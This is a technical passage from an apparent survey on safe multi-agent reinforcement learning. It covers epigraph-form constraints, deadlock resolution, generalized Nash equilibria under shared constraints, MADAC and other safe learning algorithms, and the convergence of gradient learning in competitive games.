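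The epigraph form avoids the multiplier by introducing a cost budget $z$. Let $J^\pi$ be the task cost of joint policy $\pi$ from a given state, and let $B^\pi$ be its worst future safety value. Instead of minimizing $J^\pi$ subject to $B^\pi \le 0$, one solves

$$\min_z\ z \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_\pi\, \max\{B^\pi,\ J^\pi - z\} \le 0.$$

The inner problem is to find the policy whose worst violation, of either safety or the budget, is smallest. The outer problem is to find the smallest budget that some policy can meet safely. Together they have the same solution as the original problem, because a policy that meets budget $z$ safely has a cost of at most $z$, and no safe policy can have a lower cost than the original optimum.

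Suppose a robot has to cross 10 m at a constant speed $v$ of at most 2 m/s, and its cost is the travel time. Then $J = 10/v$ and $B = v - 2$.

| Budget $z$ | Best speed in the inner problem | Inner value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1.10 m/s | $-0.90$ | Safe, but slow |
| 5 s | 2.00 m/s | $0$ | The optimum |
| 3 s | 2.70 m/s | $+0.70$ | Breaks the speed limit |

A learner can train a policy for a range of budgets and choose the budget later, but an error in this choice can make the robot unsafe. With a budget of 4.8 seconds, only 0.2 seconds too tight, the solution to the inner problem is 2.06 m/s, which exceeds the limit. Aiming for an inner value slightly below zero would provide a margin.

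Def-MARL, a 2025 algorithm, and a continuous-time method presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 both use the epigraph form for cooperating agents. The form addresses the conflict between cost and safety during training but does not prove stability. If the cost $J$ is the discounted distance to the goal, a deadlock gives a higher $J$ than a prompt arrival, but the policy with the lowest $J$ may still leave some agents short of their goals. Experimenters therefore have to count arrivals separately.

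### Getting stalled agents moving again

As the tests of GCBF+ became more crowded, a smaller share of its agents reached their goals. InforMARL's share stayed near 100% in all environments, but its safety rate dropped significantly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some GCBF+ agents get stuck in deadlocks that their goal-seeking controller can't resolve. InforMARL rewards its agents for arriving, so they have an incentive to leave the direct path, even at some risk of a collision.

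A combined success rate can obscure this difference. If 80% of the agents avoid collisions and 80% arrive, between 60% and 80% do both. A designer cannot tell from the combined rate whether to improve the barrier or the way agents get around each other.

One way to add convergence is to keep the safety filter and put a supervisor above the goal-seeking controller. The supervisor detects robots that have almost stopped before reaching their goals, and a path planner then gives them temporary goals. Zhang and colleagues say they are working on a high-level planner for this purpose.

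When the two swapping robots meet head-on, each robot's speed falls as $2.5e^{-t}$ metres per second. A supervisor that reacts to speeds below 0.05 m/s would intervene after 3.9 seconds. It could then send one robot to a point 1 m to one side of the meeting place and the other 1 m to the opposite side. The filter permits this because the robots can slide past each other without coming closer. From there, robots with equal gains can drive straight to their goals and stay at least about 1.9 m apart.

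The filter stays active during the detour, so a bad plan delays the robots but does not make them less safe. The supervisor also supplies the memory that hybrid control uses to get around the topological limit.

To guarantee arrival, the designer would have to show that every detour ends and that the robots need only finitely many. The second condition can fail for the robots with the strong sideways gain, which slide back into the deadlock from any angle below 31°. If the planner returns control at 20°, they get stuck again, and the supervisor repeats the same detour forever. The supervisor therefore needs to record earlier stalls and make the next detour longer. It also needs to detect when a robot is waiting its turn at a narrow passage, because moving that robot could create a new deadlock.

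Reinforcement learning can replace the planner with a policy that chooses the temporary goals. The policy can react quickly and may need only local observations, whereas a central planner needs the positions of all the robots involved. But the policy may fail in arrangements that did not appear in training, while a complete path planner finds a route in its model whenever one exists. If the policy fails, the robots get stuck, but the filter still keeps them from colliding.

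## What kind of equilibrium do cooperating agents reach under shared safety constraints?

When agents share a safety constraint, what one agent may do depends on what the others do. For example, if one robot is inside a narrow passage, a second robot has to wait. An ordinary Nash equilibrium compares each agent's policy with every alternative, including those that would cause a collision. A generalized Nash equilibrium compares it only with alternatives that satisfy the shared constraints.

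### The equilibrium and the team optimum

Let $J(\pi)$ be the objective that the agents share, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of joint policies that satisfy the constraints. Li and Azizan define a generalized Nash equilibrium as a joint policy $\pi^* \in \mathcal{F}$ with

$$J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \le J(\pi^*)$$

for every agent $i$ and every policy $\pi_i$ that keeps $(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*)$ in $\mathcal{F}$. If the agents have different rewards, each agent's own value replaces $J$, as in the definition in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

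A joint policy is team-optimal if no other joint policy in $\mathcal{F}$ has a higher $J$. It is person-by-person optimal if no agent can raise $J$ by a permitted change to its own policy alone. For a cooperating team, a person-by-person optimum is the same as a generalized Nash equilibrium. Every team optimum is person-by-person optimal, but a person-by-person optimum can have a much lower $J$ than a team optimum.

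Suppose two agents draw amounts $x_1$ and $x_2$ from a shared power supply and want to maximize $x_1 + 2x_2$, subject to $x_1, x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. At any point on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, an agent that draws more breaks the constraint, and an agent that draws less lowers the team's value. Every point on the line is therefore a generalized Nash equilibrium, with values from 1 at $(1, 0)$ to 2 at $(0, 1)$. Only $(0, 1)$ is the team optimum. Where the agents end up depends on how they learn:

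| Learning from $(0, 0)$ | End point | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 optimizes first | $(1, 0)$ | 1 |
| Both follow the gradient in small steps until the supply runs out | $(1/3, 2/3)$ | 1.67 |
| Agent 2 optimizes first | $(0, 1)$ | 2 |

The shared constraint causes the problem. If each agent had its own limit, $0 \le x_i \le 1$, the only Nash equilibrium would be $(1, 1)$, which is also the team optimum. Under the shared constraint, the loss can be arbitrarily large. If agent 2's power were worth 100 per unit, the worst equilibrium would still have a value of 1, while the best would have a value of 100. Proving that training converges to a generalized Nash equilibrium therefore doesn't show that it converges to the joint policy the designer wanted.

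### Improving within an average cost limit

The first widely used algorithms for safe cooperative learning limited expected costs. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced two of them, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. In both, the agents share a reward, and the expected discounted sum of each agent's costs must stay below a limit.

The agents update their policies one after another. Each agent maximizes the estimated gain in team reward, given the updates that the agents before it have already made. These individual gains add up to the estimated gain of the whole team, so the reward cannot fall if no agent accepts a negative gain and all changes are small enough. For the costs, the proof uses the bound

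$$J_c^i(\bar\pi) \le J_c^i(\pi) + L^i(\bar\pi_i) + \nu \sum_{h} D(\pi_h, \bar\pi_h), \qquad \nu = \frac{4\gamma \max|A^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $J_c^i$ is agent $i$'s expected cost, $\bar\pi$ is the new joint policy and $L^i$ is the estimated effect of agent $i$'s own change. $D$ is the maximum over states of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. $A^i$ is the cost advantage, the extra cost of an action compared with the policy's average. If the first joint policy meets the limits, every later one does too, and the reward never falls.

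This guarantee requires very small steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and advantages of at most 1, $\nu$ is about 39,600. If an agent is 0.1 below its cost limit and $L^i$ is zero, the divergences of all agents can add up to at most about 0.0000025. An agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability could then raise the probability of one to at most about 50.1%. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian only approximate the exact procedure, so the theorem does not cover the networks they train.

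Even with exact updates, the guarantee covers an average over episodes, not every state. It also doesn't determine where the updates end. In the power example, agents that stay at $(1, 0)$ never lower the reward or break the limit.

Researchers still use both algorithms as baselines, for example in *SafeDiSTL*, but a low cost can mean that agents have not yet learned the task, rather than that they have learned to do it safely. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) compares methods on simulated robots with a speed limit. After a million interactions, the model-free baselines had costs near zero because they had not yet learned to move fast enough to break the limit.

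### When a multiplier leads to an unsafe policy

MAPPO-Lagrangian enforces its limits with Lagrange multipliers, the adjustable weights on violations described in the previous section. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023) show in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* that this approach can fail for a team, though it is sound for a single agent. They study games with a potential function, a single function that changes by exactly as much as any agent's value when that agent alone changes its policy. In a cooperative game, $J$ is a potential function. Some games with individual rewards, such as certain models of traffic congestion, also have one. Any joint policy that maximizes the potential within the constraints is a generalized Nash equilibrium.

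In their counterexample, two agents each choose action 1 or 2. The team earns 3 if both choose action 1, 4 if both choose action 2, and 2 otherwise. Both choosing action 2 costs 1, and the expected cost may be at most 1/2. If the agents choose action 2 independently with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the problem is to maximize

$$J = 3 - p - q + 3pq \quad \text{subject to} \quad pq \le \tfrac12.$$

The best solution is $p = q \approx 0.71$, with a value of about 3.09. But always choosing action 1 is also an equilibrium, with a value of 3. Every point on the curve $pq = 1/2$ is an equilibrium too, because each agent would gain by raising its own probability but the constraint forbids it. Another equilibrium is $p = q = 1/3$, with a value of only 2.67.

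A Lagrangian method maximizes $J + \lambda(\tfrac12 - pq)$ and adjusts $\lambda$. The dual problem reaches its optimal value of 3.5 at $\lambda = 1$, where two joint policies tie for the maximum. In one, both agents always choose action 1, which is safe and earns 3. In the other, both always choose action 2, which earns 4 but incurs twice the permitted cost. A learner that finds the best response to each $\lambda$ would jump between these two policies and never reach the one worth 3.09.

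The gap between 3.09 and 3.5 arises because the agents randomize independently. If both saw the same coin flip and chose action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails, they would earn 3.5 on average at an expected cost of exactly 1/2. A single controller of both agents could do this.

Alatur and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that searches for an equilibrium directly, starting from a joint policy that satisfies the constraints. In each round, every agent computes its best permitted response to the others' current policies, and only the agent with the largest gain adopts its response. The algorithm stops when no gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$. With $n$ agents, $H$ steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the potential can rise by at most $nH$, so there are at most $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds, or 240 for two agents, six steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

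The algorithm finds an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one. If both agents start with action 1 in the counterexample, it stops immediately at 3.

The equilibrium may also be unsafe in some states. In an experiment on a 4-by-4 grid, two agents had to reach a target in six steps with an expected collision cost of at most 0.1. They never collided under their initial policy, but under the policy they learned, they collided with probability 0.1. The constraint limited only the average cost, and the agents reached that limit because a small risk of collision allowed more reward. Under one solution of the dual problem, they collided in every episode.

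Later work needs less coordination or covers more games. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) studies agents that learn independently and proves that a joint policy that nearly satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum is also nearly a constrained Nash equilibrium. The bound on how much an agent could still gain by changing its own policy grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it is loose for long horizons. For games without constraints, *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that every finite Markov game has an approximate potential function. Maximizing this function gives a Nash equilibrium up to an error $\alpha$, so the result is informative only if $\alpha$ is small.

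### A value function for safety

Li and Azizan require state-wise safety instead of a low average cost. Their method first learns which joint states the team can keep safe. For a fixed joint policy, the safety value of a state $x$ is

$$V_h(x) = \inf_{t \ge 0}\ \gamma_h^{\,t+1}\, h(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x,$$

where $h$ is non-negative at permitted states and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Separating the present from the future gives the recursion

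$$V_h(x) = \gamma_h \min\{h(x),\ V_h(x')\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state. Like $-B(x)$ in the previous section, the value is negative exactly when the trajectory violates the constraint at some point, so the states with $V_h \ge 0$ form a controlled invariant set.

The discount has two side effects. For a trajectory that is safe forever, the terms $\gamma_h^{t+1}h(x_t)$ shrink towards zero, so $V_h$ is exactly 0, whether the agents stay 50 m or 1 cm apart. $V_h$ therefore identifies safe states but doesn't reward a larger safety margin. From states where the team cannot avoid a violation, later violations count for less. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, an immediate violation of $h = -1$ has a value of $-0.99$, while a worse violation of $-1.5$ after 100 steps has a value of only $-0.54$. A policy that maximizes $V_h$ would choose the later, more serious violation.

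Li and Azizan improve the joint policy by letting the agents choose actions one at a time in random order, each responding to the latest choices of the others. With $n$ agents and $C$ actions each, this takes $Cn$ evaluations per state, whereas searching all combinations of actions for the one with the highest safety value takes $C^n$. For ten agents with five actions each, that is 50 evaluations instead of about 9.8 million.

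The procedure converges because updating the joint policy never lowers its safety value in any state. Let $V_h$ be the old joint policy's safety value. No agent's turn can lower the one-step quantity $\gamma_h \min\{h(x), V_h(f(x,u))\}$, because the agent can always keep its previous action. After all $n$ turns, this quantity is therefore at least as high under the new joint action as under the old one in every state. Applying this inequality again at each state along the new trajectory extends the result from one step to the new policy's full safety value.

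The values therefore never fall, and they have an upper bound. There are finitely many deterministic policies, and each agent keeps its current action when there is a tie, so the updates eventually stop. At that point, no agent can improve its action in any state while the others keep their policies. Each agent's policy then solves the single-agent problem that treats the other agents as part of the environment, so the joint safety policy is a Nash equilibrium.

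This equilibrium may miss states that the team could keep safe. Suppose two robots carry a beam towards a step. If both lift, the beam clears the step. If neither lifts, it scrapes the step, with $h = -1$. If only one lifts, the beam tips over, with $h = -3$. When the initial policy has neither robot lift, a change by one robot alone lowers $h$, so the procedure keeps that policy and classifies the state as unsafe. It would classify the same state as safe if the initial policy had both robots lift. The safe set it finds therefore depends on the initial policy and, in general, on the order of updates.

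### One policy for safety and one for the task

Each agent also learns a task policy, which earns reward inside the safe set. Li and Azizan call the combined procedure multi-agent dual policy iteration. Each round has four steps:

1. The agents improve their safety policies in turn and compute the new safe set, $S = \{x : V_h(x) \ge 0\}$.
2. At states outside the previous safe set, each agent copies its safety policy into its task policy.
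3. They evaluate the discounted reward of the joint task policy.
4. At each state in $S$, the agents take turns choosing the action with the highest expected return among those that keep the next state in $S$, given the other agents' latest actions.

The copying in step 2 ensures that every agent always has a permitted action. At a state that has just entered $S$, the copied joint action keeps the team in $S$. At a state that was already in $S$, the old task action leads back into the old safe set, which lies inside the new one. The first agent can therefore keep its current action. If it changes its action, the new one must be compatible with the others' current actions, so the second agent can also keep its action. The same argument applies to each remaining agent.

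The safe set never shrinks, and it stops changing once the safety policies have converged. The argument for the safety policies then applies to the reward too. No turn lowers the expected return at any state in $S$, the return has an upper bound, and the updates stop at a generalized Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent gains by a permitted deviation.

Here "permitted" means staying inside the set $S$ that the method found, which may be smaller than the set of all states the team could keep safe. The difference doesn't matter when only one agent deviates. Suppose agent $i$ could leave $S$ and still avoid every violation. The other agents follow their safety policies outside $S$, so agent $i$ could make a state outside $S$ safe by changing only its own policy, which contradicts the Nash equilibrium of the safety policies. Two agents that deviate together, like the robots with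 the beam, could still do better.

### How MADAC performs

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions and deterministic dynamics, although Li and Azizan extend them to random dynamics in a remark. Robots have continuous states and actions, so nobody can list the permitted actions at each state. The deep-learning version, Multi-Agent Dual Actor-Critic (MADAC), uses neural networks for both policies and both value functions. Outside the estimated safe set, it trains the task policy to imitate the safety policy. Inside the set, it replaces the hard restriction on actions with a Lagrange multiplier for each agent and averages the loss over sampled states. Li and Azizan acknowledge that this version loses the strict guarantees.

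The estimated safe set is also sensitive to small errors. When values are computed exactly, safe states have a value of 0, while a state 500 steps before a violation of $h = -1$ has a value of only $-0.0065$ for $\gamma_h = 0.99$. A network has to distinguish these two values to classify the state correctly.

The tests used three simulated robots, with each agent controlling some of the joints of one body. Every task rewarded running forward.

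| Robot | Division of the joints | State constraints |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 agents × 3, or 3 × 2 | Torso angle between $-0.3$ and $0.3$; speed at most 2.5 |
| Walker2D | 2 × 3, or 3 × 2 | Torso height 1.0 to 1.8; speed at most 1.5 |
| Ant | 2 × 4, or 4 × 2 | Torso height 0.2 to 1.0; limited tilt; no contact with zigzag walls |

Li and Azizan compared MADAC with two safe algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, and two that ignore the constraints, HAPPO and HASAC. They ran five random seeds and reported the results as training curves, without a table of final values. HAPPO and HASAC violated the constraints heavily on all three robots. MADAC earned much higher rewards than the two safe algorithms. MAPPO-Lagrangian was about as safe as MADAC on HalfCheetah but violated the constraints more often on the other two robots. MACPO did not learn to avoid violations even on HalfCheetah.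 On Ant, MADAC earned about as much reward as HASAC with far fewer violations.

These results favour MADAC, but MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian were designed for average limits, so the comparison is partly between methods with different goals. State-wise safety requires zero violations, so having fewer violations per episode does not establish it. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) uses a stricter measure in its comparison with MAPPO-Lagrangian, the share of agents that stay safe over the whole trajectory. The MADAC curves also don't test the claimed equilibrium, because they don't show whether any agent could still gain by deviating. Gradient training compares only nearby policies, so it can be expected to reach at most a local generalized Nash equilibrium. *PDO-Split* (2026), a paper on fast solvers for games with shared constraints, defines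 this as a joint strategy from which no agent gains by a small permitted change.

### Settled policies and moving robots

A team can keep moving after dual policy iteration has converged, like the patrolling robots of the first section. With finitely many states, deterministic dynamics and a fixed deterministic joint policy, every trajectory eventually revisits a state and then repeats the same cycle. An equilibrium state is a cycle of length one, but neither the condition $V_h \ge 0$ nor the generalized Nash condition limits the cycle's length. In the MADAC tests, a robot at rest would have failed the task, so the results provide no evidence about convergence to a resting state.

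A generalized Nash equilibrium can also leave agents stopped short of their goals. Suppose the two robots that deadlock on a line share a reward for being close to their goals, and their policies make them stand still once they meet. Each robot can then only stand still or back away, so neither can raise the reward alone, and standing still is a generalized Nash equilibrium. In an open plane, standing still would not be an equilibrium, because one robot could drive around the other and reach its goal.

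### Choosing among equilibria

One way to avoid poor equilibria is to make all agents face the same price for the shared resource. In the power example at $(1, 0)$, agent 1 would pay at most 1 for another unit of power, while agent 2 would pay up to 2. A variational generalized Nash equilibrium requires one common price. For a team with a smooth objective, it is a point $x^*$ in the feasible set with

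$$\nabla J(x^*)^\top (x - x^*) \le 0 \quad \text{for every feasible } x.$$

At $(1, 0)$, moving towards $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 2)\cdot(-1, 1) = 1$, so the condition fails. Only $(0, 1)$ satisfies it. Whenever $J$ is concave and the feasible set is convex, the variational equilibria of a cooperative game are exactly its team optima.

A common price doesn't ensure that learning settles. Suppose the price $\lambda$ rises at the rate $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, and each agent adjusts its power at a rate equal to its value per unit minus the price. Once agent 1 has dropped out, the remaining dynamics are

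$$\dot x_2 = 2 - \lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = x_2 - 1.$$

These equations describe an undamped oscillation around the right answer, and agent 2 draws too much power during half of each cycle. If extra power had diminishing returns, for example through a term $-x_2^2/2$ in the objective, the oscillation would die out. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) studies variational equilibria under linear shared constraints and assumes strong monotonicity, which provides this kind of damping but does not hold in the power example.

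Stochastic policies can also make the joint feasible set nonconvex. In the counterexample of Alatur and colleagues, the constraint $pq \le 1/2$ leaves each agent an interval to choose from once the other's choice is fixed, but the joint set contains $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ but not their midpoint. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) investigates the existence and computation of equilibria in such games, where the constraints are concave for each player separately. Even a proof that equilibria exist would not show which one a cooperating team reaches by learning.

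Designers can also repeat the training with different starting policies and update orders and keep the best result. Suppose ten agents share the power supply, and one produces 2 per unit of power while the others produce 1. If the first agent to update takes all the power, a run with a random update order reaches the optimum with probability 1/10. Twenty independent runs reach it at least once with probability 88%.

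Updating agents in pairs addresses the cause more directly. From $(1, 0)$, two agents that choose together can transfer all the power to agent 2, and the two robots with the beam can start lifting together. For ten agents with five actions each, checking the joint actions of every pair takes 1,125 evaluations per state, compared with 50 for single agents and 9.8 million for the full team. Pairwise updates still fail if three robots have to lift together.

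## When agents compete, does training settle at the intended equilibrium?

The convergence proofs for cooperating teams rely on a shared objective that no update lowers. Competing agents usually have no such objective, because an update that helps one agent can undo another agent's progress. Training may then circle an equilibrium forever, move away from it, or settle at a joint policy that is not an equilibrium of the game. All three outcomes occur in games with two agents that each have one policy parameter.

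### Learning as a dynamical system

Let $x_i$ be the parameters of agent $i$'s policy and $f_i$ its cost, which is its expected return with the sign reversed. In simultaneous gradient learning, every agent repeatedly takes a small step down the gradient of its own cost:

$$x_{i,t+1} = x_{i,t} - \gamma\,\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}(x_t).$$

For a small step size $\gamma$, the parameters approximately follow $\dot x = -\omega(x)$, where $\omega$ stacks the agents' individual gradients. The state of this system is the set of policies, and time is training time.

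Learning stops at any point $x$ where $\omega(x) = 0$. Whether it returns there after a small disturbance depends on the Jacobian $D\omega$, the matrix of derivatives of $\omega$. In continuous time, a deviation along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ changes as $e^{-\lambda t}$. If every eigenvalue has a positive real part, learning converges to the resting point from nearby. If any eigenvalue has a negative real part, learning moves away from the resting point for almost every nearby start. With a finite step size $\gamma$, each step multiplies the deviation by $1 - \gamma\lambda$, so convergence requires $|1-\gamma\lambda| < 1$ for every eigenvalue.

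A resting point is a local Nash equilibrium if each agent's cost curves upwards in its own parameters, so that any small deviation by one agent alone raises its cost. This test uses only the diagonal blocks of $D\omega$, which contain those curvatures. The eigenvalues also depend on the off-diagonal blocks, which describe how a change in one agent's parameters affects another agent's gradient.

### Three small games

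In each of these games, agent 1 chooses $x$, agent 2 chooses $y$, and learning rests at the origin.

| Cost of agent 1 | Cost of agent 2 | Eigenvalues of $D\omega$ | Is the origin a Nash equilibrium? | Learning near the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $xy$ | $-xy$ | $\pm i$ | Yes | Circles it |
| $x^2/2 + 2xy$ | $y^2/2 + 2xy$ | $3$ and $-1$ | Yes | Leaves |
| $-x^2/4 + 2xy$ | $y^2 - 2xy$ | $0.75 \pm 1.56i$ | No | Converges |

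Suppose one agent controls $x$ and has cost $xy$, while the other controls $y$ and has cost $-xy$. The origin is a Nash equilibrium because neither agent can change its cost while the other stays at zero. In continuous time, the learning dynamics are $\dot x = -y$ and $\dot y = x$, so the parameters circle the origin at a constant distance. With discrete steps of 0.1, each update multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so it grows by a factor of about 1.64 over 100 steps. Smaller steps slow the growth but do not stop it. With steps of 0.01, the same amount of training takes 1,000 steps and multiplies the distance by about 1.05.

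**Leaving a Nash equilibrium.** The second game could describe two robots that approach each other head-on and choose sideways positions $x$ and $y$. A detour costs $x^2/2$ or $y^2/2$, and the term $2xy$ penalizes choosing the same side. At the origin, a robot that moves aside alone only pays for the detour, so the origin is a Nash equilibrium. However,

$$D\omega = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

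has the eigenvalue $-1$ in the direction $(1, -1)$. If the robots start 0.01 to opposite sides, steps of 0.1 take them to a distance of 1 in 49 steps. If they can move at most 1 to either side, they stop at $(1,-1)$, which is also a Nash equilibrium and where each has a cost of $-1.5$ instead of 0. A designer would be glad that learning left the origin.

In the third game, training converges to the origin, which is not an equilibrium. Agent 2's cost is $(y-x)^2 - x^2$, so its best choice is always $y = x$. Agent 1's cost is lower when $x$ is far from zero and on the opposite side of zero from $y$. With $y$ fixed at 0, agent 1's cost is highest at $x = 0$, and moving to $x = 1$ would reduce it from 0 to $-0.25$.

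Agent 1 stays at $x = 0$ because agent 2 learns too. When $x$ moves away from zero, $y$ follows, and once $y = x$, agent 1's gradient pushes $x$ back. If $x$ may range from $-1$ to 1, the game has an equilibrium in which agent 1 chooses $-1$ or 1 at random and agent 2 chooses 0. A policy with a single deterministic $x$ cannot represent this equilibrium. An engineer who saw the learning curves flatten could not tell from them that agent 1 had ended at the worst point available to it.

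### Which equilibria attract

*On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) compares attractors with Nash equilibria in families of games that include these examples. The results depend on the type of game.

| Type of game | Does every regular Nash equilibrium attract? | Is every attractor a Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | Yes | No |
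| Potential | No | Yes |
| General-sum | No | No |

A "regular" equilibrium here is one where each agent's cost function curves strictly upwards in that agent's own parameters and $D\omega$ has no zero eigenvalue. The circling game fails the curvature condition, so it does not contradict the first row. "Attractor" means a resting point whose eigenvalues all have positive real parts.

Their main theorem is that gradient learning from a random start has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle point, a resting point where some eigenvalues have positive real parts and others negative. The theorem assumes twice-differentiable costs, a bound $L$ on the size of $D\omega$, step sizes below $1/L$, and an open, convex set of parameters that updates never leave. A second version covers noisy gradients, as in reinforcement learning. It requires unbiased gradient estimates with finite variance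 and some noise in every direction, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and parameters that stay bounded.

Neither version implies that learning converges. Any smooth motion of two scalar parameters is gradient learning for some pair of costs, since integrating the motion gives each cost. Mazumdar and colleagues point out that the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard example of a limit cycle, corresponds to a two-player game, and the chaotic Lorenz system corresponds to a three-player game. Learning that never settles may still stay inside a bounded trapping region.

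Mazumdar and colleagues estimated how often policy gradients avoid an equilibrium by sampling games in which two players control a linear system with two state variables. Each player uses linear feedback and has a quadratic cost. For each parameter setting, they drew 1,000 random systems, computed a global Nash equilibrium for each and checked its eigenvalues. In the worst settings, the equilibrium was a strict saddle in about 25% of the games. The paper is inconsistent about the lowest rate across settings, giving it as 0% in one sentence and at least 5% in the next.

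In these games, a Nash equilibrium can stabilize the controlled system without being stable under policy-gradient training. Both players' costs are finite at the equilibrium and penalize every deviation of the state from zero, so the state must converge to zero and the closed loop is asymptotically stable. However, policy-gradient training that starts near the equilibrium policies moves away from them in up to a quarter of the samples.

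### Interaction strength and learning rates

For two agents with one parameter each, write

$$D\omega = \begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d\end{pmatrix}.$$

*Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020) classifies every resting point of this kind. In the notation used here, a regular Nash equilibrium has $a > 0$ and $d > 0$, while stability requires $a + d > 0$ and $ad > bc$. The classification assumes smooth costs and describes behaviour only near the resting point.

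Whether interaction helps or hurts stability depends on the sign of $bc$. In a potential game $b = c$, so $bc$ is positive and strong interaction breaks the stability condition. For example, if we replace the coupling 2 in the second game with $k$, the origin attracts only when $|k| < 1$. In a zero-sum game $b = -c$, so $bc$ is negative and interaction helps stabilize points, including ones that are not equilibria. The third game has this kind of coupling, and if we replace its 2 with $k$, the false attractor exists only when $|k| > 1$.

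If agent 2 learns $\tau$ times as fast as agent 1, the stability conditions become $a + \tau d > 0$ and $\tau(ad - bc) > 0$. At a regular Nash equilibrium, the first condition always holds and $\tau$ cannot change the sign of the second, so the learning rates don't affect stability. At a non-Nash attractor, either $a$ or $d$ is not positive, and some choice of $\tau$ makes it unstable. In the third game, the origin attracts for $\tau > 1/4$ and repels for $\tau < 1/4$, because agent 2 then adapts too slowly to follow agent 1.

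When each agent has one parameter, a simple test for false attractors is therefore to repeat the training with different learning rates and see whether the result survives. The test is less reliable for neural networks because, as Chasnov and colleagues note, changing the learning rates can also destabilize a genuine Nash equilibrium when each agent has several parameters. A companion paper by Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) shows an exception: regular Nash equilibria of two-player zero-sum games attract at every ratio of learning rates, even when agents have many parameters.

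### Agents that know only their own rewards

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) shows that, for a large class of uncoupled learning rules, even a cleverer rule than gradient descent would not always find the equilibrium. Learning is uncoupled if each agent's update may depend on everyone's current policy and on its own payoff function, but not on the payoff functions of others. Gradient learning is uncoupled.

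One of their two proofs uses a game in which three players each have two actions. Player 1 wants to choose a different action from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability 1/2.

1. Change player 3's payoffs slightly. To keep player 3 indifferent, player 1 must now use one action with some other probability $y$ near 1/2, while players 2 and 3 still use 1/2. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must come to rest at this new point.
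2. Player 1's payoffs are the same as before, so an uncoupled rule moves player 1 in the same way in both games. In the original game, player 1 must therefore also stand still at $(y, 1/2, 1/2)$, for every $y$ near 1/2.
3. Player 1's rate of change thus doesn't respond to its own probability, and the first diagonal entry of the Jacobian is zero. The same argument applies to the other two players.
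4. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which is zero here. They cannot all lie on the stable side, so the rule fails to make the original equilibrium attract.

The theorem assumes continuous time and a smooth, deterministic rule that uses only the current policies. It also requires convergence in every game of the family, with all eigenvalues strictly on the stable side at each equilibrium. It therefore does not exclude rules that converge in particular types of games, such as the two-person zero-sum, two-person potential and dominance-solvable games that Hart and Mas-Colell mention. An agent that knows a game is zero-sum, for example, can infer its opponent's payoffs from its own.

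Hart and Mas-Colell later proved, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, that agents who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure Nash equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists. The result applies to repeated play of a one-shot game, and such a search may take far too long for policies with millions of parameters. If a designer trains every agent in one simulator, it is more practical to use a training algorithm that is not uncoupled and can draw on all the reward functions.

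### What helps training settle

In potential games, agents that follow their own gradients are in effect all descending one function. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that learning from a random start then almost surely converges to a local Nash equilibrium if the costs are three times differentiable, the earlier conditions on step sizes and parameters hold, and the updates have a limit. Work on Markov potential games extends such results to agents that act over many steps. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) cites several of these results, including one on independent natural policy gradient, a version of policy gradient that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects behaviour.

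An equilibrium at a corner of the policy space can attract for a simpler reason. At $(1,-1)$ in the second game, each robot's gradient pushes it against its limit, and the push is strong enough that a small change by the other robot can't reverse it. The same holds for strict Nash equilibria in games with finitely many actions, where every agent strictly prefers the action it is using. The origin of the second game is also strict in the sense that any deviation raises the deviator's cost, but the gradients there are zero, so a small change by one robot determines which way the other moves.

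Regularization adds curvature to the costs. If we add $\eta/2$ times the square of each agent's own parameter to its cost in the circling game, the eigenvalues become $\eta \pm i$ and the circles turn into inward spirals. With steps of 0.1 and $\eta = 0.1$, the distance shrinks to about 0.61 of its initial value in 100 steps. With $\eta = 0.02$, the distance still grows, because the curvature is too weak to offset the growth caused by the finite steps. Regularization can also move the equilibrium. For costs $(x-1)(y-1)$ and $-(x-1)(y-1)$, the equilibrium is at $(1, 1)$, but with $\eta = 0.1$ learning settles at about $(1.09, 0.89)$.

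Optimistic updates avoid this shift. Each agent extrapolates from its last two gradients $g_t$ and $g_{t-1}$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\,(2g_t - g_{t-1}).$$

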